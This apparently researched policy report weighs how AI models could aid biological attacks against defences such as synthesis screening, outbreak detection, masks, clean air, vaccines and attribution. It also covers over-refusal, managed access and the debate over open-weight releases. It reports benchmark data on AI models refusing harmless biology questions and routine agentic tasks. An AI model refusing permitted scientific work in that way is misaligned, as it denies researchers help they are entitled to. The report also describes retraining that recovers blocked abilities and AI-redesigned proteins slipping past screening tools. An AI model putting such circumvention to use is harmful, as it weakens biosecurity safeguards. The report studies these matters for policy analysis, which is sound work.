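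Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues stress that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen, with laboratory confirmation. Designing one is much harder than producing a working bacteriophage because a human pathogen would need several further properties.

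The usual safeguard for these models is to exclude some data from training. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left many viral proteins out of its open version. Neither exclusion has been fully effective. Researchers who retrained Evo 2 on viral data gave it a modest ability to make predictions about a human virus, and testers found that ESM3 could often still reconstruct proteins related to those its developers had tried to exclude. Chan and colleagues also describe weight locking, which alters a model's weights to make retraining less effective. It hindered standard retraining methods, but attackers who understood it recovered some of the blocked abilities.

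Maiwald and colleagues estimate that recovery would cost less than $80 for even the largest protein model in their own study. That excludes the cost of finding the data, because most of it is already public. They also found a reason to think that controlling data could work. When they removed certain families of viruses from a model's training data, the model did worse mainly on those families, and what it learned about other viruses did little to make up for the loss. Someone who wants a model to be good at a particular family therefore needs data on that family, which cheap computing can't replace.

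Published data, like published weights, cannot be recalled, so new controls would mainly affect data that scientists have not yet produced or released. These controls could delay the abilities that future models would gain from those data until another laboratory published something similar. Many companies already keep their data private. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said she was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. She sees human genome data as a precedent for managed access, since researchers can already obtain them under conditions that protect privacy and security.

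Nobody appears to have estimated how many months such controls would gain. The delay would probably be longest for expensive measurements that few laboratories can make, and shortest for ordinary genome sequences, which many laboratories can produce and health agencies need to share quickly during an outbreak.

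## Which defences could be built in the time, and how long does each take?

Defences outside the AI model can keep materials from an attacker, slow the spread of a disease or help investigators find whoever released it. Most would also help in a natural pandemic. But these defences take a long time to put in place. The quickest is due in about a year, and the slowest could take more than ten years.

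RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that combines nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, its researchers considered what different kinds of attacker can do at each step from first idea to usable weapon, and then how much harder each measure would make those steps. They wanted a combination that would work in many scenarios, because nobody knows how fast AI will improve at biology or who will misuse it first.

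Three of the nine measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through safeguards for open models and managed access. One expands checks on customers and the biological materials they buy. Three more are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response. The last two are real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

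RAND combines access controls with deterrence because attackers differ. Someone with little money or training may give up if they can't get information or materials. A state can probably get both, so the aim is to convince it that an attack would fail or that investigators would trace the attack back to it. RAND also finds that some of the measures will take years to build and that several become less effective if the United States acts alone. Synthesis screening has had both problems.

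### Synthesis screening

Laboratories routinely order DNA and RNA online. A seller that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, its staff check the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. An AI model can help someone understand a virus's genetic sequence, but someone still has to make the physical molecule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore describes these sellers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing about biology and being able to use it.

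Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused, and by the middle of that decade private groups were writing screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) names five founders, including GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. The US government issued its own voluntary guidance in 2010.

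There was a reasonable case for leaving screening voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when the technology changes, and that industry standards encouraged by government would work better. But screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a company that doesn't screen can win business from one that does. Gammack, who works at a synthesis company, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and asks Congress for enforceable rules.

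The government introduced the first penalty for ignoring DNA screening in April 2024. A new framework required anyone who received federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from sellers that screened orders, although sellers largely vouched for their own screening. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), sellers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), with changes due on 13 October 2026.

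President Trump rescinded the order behind the framework in January 2025. In May he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, US Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the office that it was still unclear whether a new version existed. Meanwhile, the old timetable still caused confusion. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that in eleven days sellers would have to start flagging sequences based on what they do, as well as what they resemble. The promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

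#### The rules of November 2026

The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It still applies only to recipients of federal life-science funding, but it no longer relies on sellers' own assurances. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main provisions. Recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

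NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screeners and suppliers catch them. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Recipients of federal funding who break the rules can lose it immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

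The government will phase in these requirements over 340 days, so they take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the president asked for a new policy. Writing the policy took 18 months, though he had allowed three. Screening should have been an easy case, since *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that both parties and industry support it. Defences with more opponents, or with no existing system to build on, could easily take longer.

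*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* in which biosecurity experts gave the policy cautious praise. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, but found some important provisions vague and objected to the minimum length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones but doesn't require them to.

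The largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any seller. A lone attacker is unlikely to be using federal money, so the policy will stop that person only if it leads sellers to screen other orders too. Some sellers will probably do this because screening every order is simpler than running two systems. NTI warns that sellers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future president could revise the policy.

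Legislation could close this gap. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, S. 3741, that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. There is also a House bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American synthesis companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. FAI, a policy research group that helped organise the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

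NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the session that starts in January 2027, with binding rules a year later. On that schedule, the rules would be finished in the first half of 2028, and sellers would then need some time to comply. A reasonable estimate is that the whole American market would comply by late 2028 or 2029, if Congress acts at all.

#### Sellers in other countries

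About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. A US-only rule would leave many of them free to skip screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many providers are not explicitly required to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject.

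Britain and the European Union have moved in the same direction as the United States. The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed legal duties for sellers as part of its planned Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign sellers will need to meet them to keep their federally funded American customers. This gives large exporters a strong incentive to comply, but not small companies that sell only in their own countries. ChinaTalk proposes raising the subject in the AI talks between the United States and China. It expects less resistance to this than to limits on AI itself, because synthesis companies, not AI developers, would bear most of the cost.

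Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, has published the clearest target for screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want screening to stay cheap and convenient for legitimate customers, and attackers to be unable to tell which sellers would let an order through.

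That uncertainty matters because a fifth of providers might still not screen. If the other 80% do, and 90% of those would recognise a particular dangerous order, an attacker who chose a provider at random would have a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knew which providers don't screen would have almost no chance of it. Screening by 80% of providers would therefore be a strong defence against an ill-informed novice but a weaker one against an organised group.

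#### AI-designed sequences

AI has also made screening harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known harmful proteins so that some screening tools failed to recognise them. Developers then updated the tools, and the updated tools caught most of the redesigned proteins but not all. A database of known threats is less useful when a sequence can keep a dangerous function without closely resembling anything in it. Gammack concludes that making screening mandatory is not enough unless the technology also improves.

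AI may also help with this. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Radical Numerics, a start-up, has built a model that the company says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

#### Cost and effect

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total cost of mandatory screening, but it is probably small compared with the cost of other defences. If the world's laboratories spent $5 billion a year on synthetic DNA and screening added 2% to the price, screening would cost $100 million a year. The $5 billion and the 2% are both assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the value of researchers' time lost to delayed orders.

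Screening should work best against novices, who depend most on suppliers and are least able to pass a customer check. It will stop fewer trained biologists, because some of them have a legitimate reason to order the material. Gronvall adds that DNA can be altered without synthesising it from scratch. States can make their own DNA. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected screening and much stricter AI controls together to remove most of the risk that AI adds, but they were considering screening required by law, not as a condition of receiving a grant.

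### Detecting an outbreak sooner

Early detection gives a disease less time to spread before anyone responds, though it doesn't prevent an attack. If infections double every four days, finding the outbreak two weeks sooner means the response begins with about one-eleventh as many people infected.

Hospitals usually notice a new disease when they see a group of unusually ill patients. That can take weeks if the early symptoms resemble flu or if people are infectious long before they feel ill. Sewage can reveal an infection earlier because people shed many viruses whether or not they see a doctor. But standard wastewater tests detect only particular pathogens, which might not include an engineered virus.

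Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then looks for sequences that are dangerous, unfamiliar or rapidly becoming more common from week to week. But a new virus is hard to detect because it makes up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage. Suppose one fragment in ten million comes from the virus when 1% of a city has caught it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will then find about 100 from the virus, probably enough to notice. When only 0.01% of the city has caught it, the same laboratory will find about one.

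Detecting the virus when a tenth as many people have caught it therefore takes about ten times as much sequencing. If infections double every four days, that gains about 13 days. Each further 13 days requires another tenfold increase, so cheaper sequencing is very important. Samples from travellers or nasal swabs can also help, since they may contain more of the virus and less other genetic material.

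The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national wastewater monitoring programme since 2020. It cost about $125 million in 2025, when the administration proposed cutting its budget to $25 million. Metagenomic monitoring is at an earlier stage. Several groups, including SecureBio, run pilots, but no country has a system that would reliably detect an unknown virus early in most of its cities. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that existing monitoring systems failed, and argues for continuous monitoring.

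The technology for early detection already works, so what remains is mostly paying for it, recruiting sites and agreeing who acts on an alarm. As a rough estimate, a national system might take two to four years to build and cost a few hundred million dollars a year, assuming stable funding. Early detection applies to every kind of attacker because it doesn't depend on who made the virus or how. But it is of little use without a way to respond to an alarm.

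### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Masks and clean air can be used on the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has identified the pathogen or made a vaccine. They work against an engineered airborne virus as well as a natural one. To end an epidemic, these and other measures must reduce the average number of people each patient infects to less than one. If that number starts at three, they must prevent more than two-thirds of transmission. If masks prevented half, and clean air prevented half of what remained, the number would drop to 0.75. Real reductions would probably be smaller, since people take their masks off at home and when they eat.

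In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought the country would need in a severe year-long pandemic. Disposable masks are bulky and expire. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters last for years and protect better. If each cost $30, the government could equip 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion. Storage, spare filters and training might double or triple the total.

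A government could probably assemble this stockpile of masks in one to three years, because manufacturers already know how to make them. It would need money and storage space, but no scientific breakthrough or new law. By protecting essential workers, the stockpile would keep hospitals, power stations and food supplies running, which would limit the damage of an outbreak even if the disease kept spreading among everyone else.

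Cleaner air takes much longer. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps all reduce the amount of live virus that people inhale. A standard model of airborne infection gives the chance that a person in a room becomes infected as

P = 1 − e^(−D)

where D is the dose of virus they inhale, measured so that a dose of 1 infects 63% of people. When the air is well mixed, D is inversely proportional to the rate at which the room's air is cleaned. If the chance of infection during a meeting was 20%, D was 0.22. Cleaning the air three times as fast reduces D to 0.07 and the chance of infection to about 7%.

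In 2023 ASHRAE, an engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a building should be able to supply during an outbreak. It has no legal force unless a government adopts it. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, totalling about 97 billion square feet. Even at only a dollar per square foot, upgrading them all would cost almost $100 billion. Owners also tend to replace ventilation only when they renovate, which may be every 20 years or so.

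Hospitals, airports and schools could get cleaner indoor air first, perhaps within three to five years. Covering most public buildings would more plausibly take six to fifteen years. Portable filters are faster to install, but they are noisier and need maintenance. The strongest argument for the expense is that cleaner air would also reduce flu, colds and perhaps smoke-related illness every year, even if there is never an attack.

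### Vaccines and broad-spectrum drugs

A vaccine can end an epidemic, while masks only slow it. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials were authorised about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days, a goal that G7 governments endorsed in 2021.

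The 100 days are a response time, counted from the discovery of an outbreak, and don't include the time needed to build a system that could respond that fast. This system would need prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, trial sites that can start at once, and factories that can switch products. CEPI's plan for 2022 to 2026 had a budget of $3.5 billion, and the full system would probably cost several times that. In August 2025 the US health department set this work back by cancelling 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to redesign.

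A 100-day vaccine response would be available in perhaps four to nine years, and possibly never for viruses from unfamiliar families. Even with that response, an outbreak that starts with 100 people and doubles every week would reach about two million in 100 days if nothing slowed it. Masks, clean air and early detection are therefore needed to keep infections low while vaccines are developed and manufactured.

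Broad-spectrum drugs could help fill that gap, because doctors can use them before anyone has identified the exact virus, but few exist. Antivirals usually target a feature of one virus or a small group, and drugs that act on the patient's own cells more often have serious side effects. A new drug typically takes about ten years to develop, so a useful set is unlikely before the mid-2030s. AI may find candidates faster, but that does little to shorten trials in people.

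Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccine research, hospital preparedness and similar measures because they help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate. But these measures only begin to help after people have been infected.

### Attribution

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. Investigators combine genetic clues from the pathogen with purchase records, intelligence and police work. Identifying the attacker can lead to an arrest before they strike again, and the risk of being caught may deter some people from attacking at all.

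Identifying an attacker can take years. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI took almost seven years to identify its main suspect, a government scientist, who died before prosecutors could charge him. In a notice carried by Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that methods have improved since then, but that the United States is not fully ready to identify whoever is responsible for the next attack. The Commission also warns that AI could design agents that escape existing methods, though it could also help investigators.

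Some progress will come as a by-product of synthesis screening. The new American policy requires suppliers to keep records for eight years, so investigators will be able to check a suspicious sequence against a list of customers. Better reference collections, trained laboratories and agreements to share evidence between countries might take another three to six years and cost about $100 million a year, though both figures are guesses.

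Attribution matters most for states and for organised groups with members or territory to protect. It does less to deter a novice who doesn't expect to be caught, and nothing to deter someone who wants the credit or expects to die. It therefore complements screening, which has the least effect on states and organised groups.

### The readiness times together

The dates below assume that governments begin or continue work at the end of 2026 and keep funding it. "Published" marks a date that a government or organisation has set for itself. The other dates are estimates based on the evidence above.

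| Defence | Approximate cost | Ready by | Basis for the date | Attackers most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for federally funded US buyers | Part of the $100 million a year below | October 2027 | Published | Novices, if sellers extend it to all customers |
| Screening across the US market | Part of the $100 million a year below | Late 2028 to 2029 | Estimate, if Congress acts in early 2027 | Novices, some trained biologists |
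| Screening by over 80% of providers | $100 million a year | 2030 | Published (Sentinel Bio's target) | Novices, some trained biologists and groups |
| Masks for essential workers | $1.5–5 billion | 2028 to 2029 | Estimate | All |
| National early detection | A few hundred million dollars a year | 2029 to 2030 | Estimate | All |
| Better attribution | $100 million a year | 2030 to 2032 | Estimate | States and organised groups |
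| Vaccines within 100 days of an outbreak | Over $10 billion | 2031 to 2035 | Estimate (only the 100 days are a published target) | All |
| Clean air in most public buildings | $100 billion | 2033 to 2041 | Estimate | All |
| A set of broad-spectrum drugs | Billions of dollars | Mid-2030s | Estimate | All |

None of these defences will be ready by the time people can probably download a model that gives trained biologists meaningful help. Assuming a lag of six to nine months, that would be between late December 2026 and March 2027. The first American screening requirements take full effect seven to ten months later. An extra six months of safeguards would cover most of that gap, but only a small part of the wait for clean air or new drugs.

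That comparison undervalues the slower defences in one respect, because most become useful before they are complete. A stockpile that covers hospital staff is worth having even if it doesn't yet cover lorry drivers, and monitoring in ten large airports might catch an outbreak before a national system exists. Screening improves less steadily, because getting one more seller to screen carefully achieves little if an attacker can find another that doesn't.

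Money would also shorten some of these times more than others. A government that doubled its order for masks could probably get them sooner. But doubling the budget for a vaccine trial doesn't make people's immune systems respond faster, and Congress can take as long to pass an inexpensive bill as an expensive one.

### The Mythos head start

The closest thing to a deliberate test of the adaptation buffer has been in computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

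Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Developers fixed both. Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that month that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But the model found flaws much faster than developers fixed them. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of those Anthropic had found.

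The length of the head start depends on which later model is counted as ending it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a version of the same class of model with more safeguards for general use, came out on 9 June, about two months later. GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking, also came out in April, so counting it shortens the lead to a few weeks. Attackers who needed an open-weight model had to wait longer. If the UK AI Security Institute's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag held for these models, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026.

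Even two months was useful because software can be repaired quickly. The model that finds a flaw can often help to write the repair, and a computer can test it within minutes. The developer can then send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. The slowest step is getting people to install it, which can still take years at a power station or a water company, as Toner feared.

Biological defences have slow steps at every stage. Researchers have to test each new vaccine in people and wait to see whether it works. Factories have to make every dose and every mask separately. Workers have to install each new ventilation system in a building that is probably in use. Legislators have to pass any new law, and they have other priorities. Executive orders can also take a long time to fulfil. The new screening policy took 18 months, although the order requiring it set a 90-day deadline.

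Screening software is the main exception. Its developers improved it within months of learning that AI-designed sequences could get past it, and sellers could install the new version like any other update. A biological version of the Mythos programme would therefore help most if it gave the people who write and test screening tools early access to new biological models. Work on masks, ventilation and vaccines has to start years before the model exists, based on a forecast.

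## What does buying the time cost?

Buying time has drawbacks even when defenders use the time well. Safeguards on closed models sometimes block honest scientists' requests. Restricting open-weight releases does more harm, because it denies the model to everyone who would have downloaded it, whatever their work. Safeguards could also make governments complacent about other defences.

### Honest scientists refused

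Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models they tested on BioTIER answered more than 98% of its 144 harmless questions. The only models that answered fewer than 90% were Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of the dangerous questions, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth. Most of the harmless questions they refused asked for basic or widely known facts about risky subjects, and few concerned ordinary biology.

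Stricter safeguards don't have to block this many harmless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the harmless questions about as often after Google tightened its safeguards as before. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam also combined a high refusal rate with only a small loss on harmless questions.

Refusals hinder scientists more when they give AI agents longer tasks, because a refusal at any step can end the whole task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, including one that resembled developing an antivenom. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had begun to reason. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

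The benchmark also has 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard, and nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine ones. Some gap was likely, because Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words. But the gap suggests that filters react largely to vocabulary. If so, some of the inconvenience to scientists brings little protection.

Wintermute and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks, many of which involve dual-use methods, so the 74% is not an error rate. Several of them also work for LatchBio or American Wetware, firms that want AI to be useful in biotechnology. One of them, Patrick Boyle, describes his daily experience of frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. The balance between refusing hazards and completing routine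 work can improve, however. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards* reports that this newer model had the best combined score so far on the two.

The most extreme over-refusal came with the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions rather than delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the filter. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that the model refused at least 8% of the questions on six of eight medical tests. It refused 17% of the questions on a test based on the American medical licensing exam, and more than 99% of those asking for the diagnosis of a rare disease. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost no questions of either kind. When the researchers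 reworded the rare-disease questions, Fable still refused 91% of those it had refused before.

Anthropic retrained the filter and reported on 7 August that this had cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. It acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable for their work. Anthropic says its system passes blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. But Okonkwo and colleagues saw no such handover in their tests through Anthropic's API, so some users may have had no answer at all.

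Scientists can also switch to another company's model when one limits its answers. In 2026 a vaccine researcher described responding to the Nigerian government's call for work on Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help with the early stages of designing a vaccine for the strains circulating in Nigeria. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the researcher now has designs ready for laboratory tests.

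This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often such refusals happen or whether DeepSeek's advice was good. But it suggests that filters that react to the name of a virus will affect scientists in countries with endemic diseases more than most. These scientists often study dangerous viruses because those viruses are killing people there.

More permissive models make safeguards less effective against attackers, but they also limit how much safeguards hold back honest scientists, who can use those models when Claude refuses to help. If open-weight models trail the leading models by about six months in biology, a refused scientist can still use a model about as capable as the leading ones were six months earlier.

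Nobody appears to have estimated the total harm from over-refusal. If 200,000 biologists each lose two hours a month to refusals, and an hour of their time is worth $60, the loss is about $290 million a year. The three inputs are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the most serious possibility, that refusals delay a treatment and patients die waiting for it. A fair comparison would count those deaths the same way as deaths from an epidemic.

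### Whom managed access leaves out

Managed access reduces this burden by giving vetted scientists a less restricted model. Anthropic does this for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models through its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". OpenAI therefore gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, while still blocking help with weapons.

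The conditions suit large institutions best. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove who they are and which organisation they represent. On the form, organisations are asked to confirm that they have a policy on misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who monitors the access. They have to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI for third-party legal claims if somebody breaks the terms.

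A drug company can easily agree to all this, but a small laboratory may have no security manager or lawyer, and a student or independent researcher may have no institution to apply through. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* sets a comparable condition for a separate offer, a team plan for scientists. The plan is limited to people who lead research at academic or non-profit institutions, though they can add members of their laboratories.

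Scientists in countries that a company does not serve can't apply at all, which makes suspicious behaviour harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). They had concealed where they were and what their work was for, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One case involved a grant proposal for research on a modified virus. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists meant harm. Concealment is a good reason for suspicion, but an honest scientist in an unserved country might also hide their location to use a tool that colleagues elsewhere already have.

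Looser conditions would help many of the people now left out, but they would also weaken the protection against trained attackers, who are the most likely to pass a credential check.

### Greenblatt's argument about open-weight models

Managed access, however well developers run it, buys time only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Governments or companies could extend that time by delaying or preventing such releases, but most of the burden would then fall on people who have never asked an AI about biology.

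Economists have published little on the value of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* cites related estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy and that open-source software may eventually contribute about 2.2% of GDP worldwide. Keeping one dangerous model closed would presumably lose far less value, since people could still pay to use it.

Ryan Greenblatt tries to weigh the costs against the benefits in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He considers models that can significantly help amateurs make and use biological weapons. He expects that releasing such models with open weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, on average, than keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks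 open release would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

These figures aren't quite consistent. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so a total of 100,000 implies an added chance of about 0.33%. Greenblatt may have meant that much by "somewhat more", or he may expect the average pandemic of this kind to be worse than COVID-19. He does say that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the risk, and that a widely reported attack could inspire others.

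His total is also about 17 times the 6,000 deaths a year in the middle estimate based on Righetti's reviewers. The probabilities are similar, so nearly all the difference comes from how many people each side expects an epidemic to kill.

| | Greenblatt | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an epidemic each year | 0.33% (implied) | 0.5% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 30 million | 1.2 million (implied) |
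| Expected deaths per year | 100,000 | 6,000 |
| Annual cost at $1–10 million per death | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $6–60 billion |

Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights could justify deaths on the scale he expects. He estimates that, to do so, openness would have to add between 0.1% and 1% to GDP compared with offering the same model only as a closed service. On the middle estimate, about a seventeenth of that would be enough, which is much easier to imagine. But the middle estimate may be too low for this purpose, because it covers only lone attackers and very small groups and is derived from medians. Greenblatt's figure may also be too high because it assumes that safeguards on closed models work well. If they removed only 40% of the risk, keeping the weights closed would save about 40,000 lives a year on his figures.

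Although he accepts this high death toll, Greenblatt thinks open release would probably do more good than harm, because he worries most about loss of control. In that scenario, very powerful AI systems take over and perhaps kill most of humanity. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and estimates that AI will kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation, through takeover and other causes. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain a model, study its internal workings and use versions that don't refuse. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects both effects to reduce the risk of losing control.

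The argument depends mostly on the size of that risk. Twenty per cent of about eight billion people is 1.6 billion. If open release causes 100,000 deaths a year, each year of it would have to lower the expected toll from AI by one part in 16,000 to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.2% of people would need a reduction of one part in 160.

Greenblatt doesn't estimate how large the reduction would be, and there might not be one. He acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he considers probably harmful overall. With so much at stake, even a tiny increase in risk would matter as much as a tiny reduction. One reader pointed out that a government such as North Korea's, which probably could not build a frontier model, might retrain an open one for harmful purposes. Greenblatt also concedes that openness would matter much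 less if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. Managed access for those researchers might therefore provide much of the benefit without the deaths.

Another reader objected that AI safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could keep only their largest models closed, and research would lose little until small models became dangerous too. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter model, that such models could be close to the frontier, and that he expected people to use larger ones in future. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less, so restricting only the largest models might extend the window from about six months to nearly a year.

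Greenblatt won't campaign for open release, which he calls "a large tax in blood", because the benefit is so uncertain. He thinks a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he thinks people who worry most about loss of control should not campaign against release either, since they would use up political goodwill to prevent something that probably helps them. He would rather press companies to keep their existing safety promises, test their models honestly and filter virology out of the training data. He also favours much stricter synthesis screening, which he thinks could remove most of the risk from amateurs.

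His position holds only up to a certain level of capability. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less sure about models that significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, but leans towards thinking their release would be harmful too.

### Would restrictions work?

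Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an unenforceable restriction has the drawbacks of a restriction without the benefits. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, when it acts on predicted harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on open-weight releases would have at least the first two features, because it would apply before any attack had taken place and would bind the developer, not the attacker.

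Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which have taken treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force to control. AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium, and they estimate that publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to maintain that gap would therefore have to keep adding controls, perhaps including licences for new models and limits on where researchers can move. They cite American restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s, which courts and later governments rolled back. Left in place, those restrictions would have held back the encryption that online banking now depends on.

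Licence terms are a milder form of control, but they have a poor record. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

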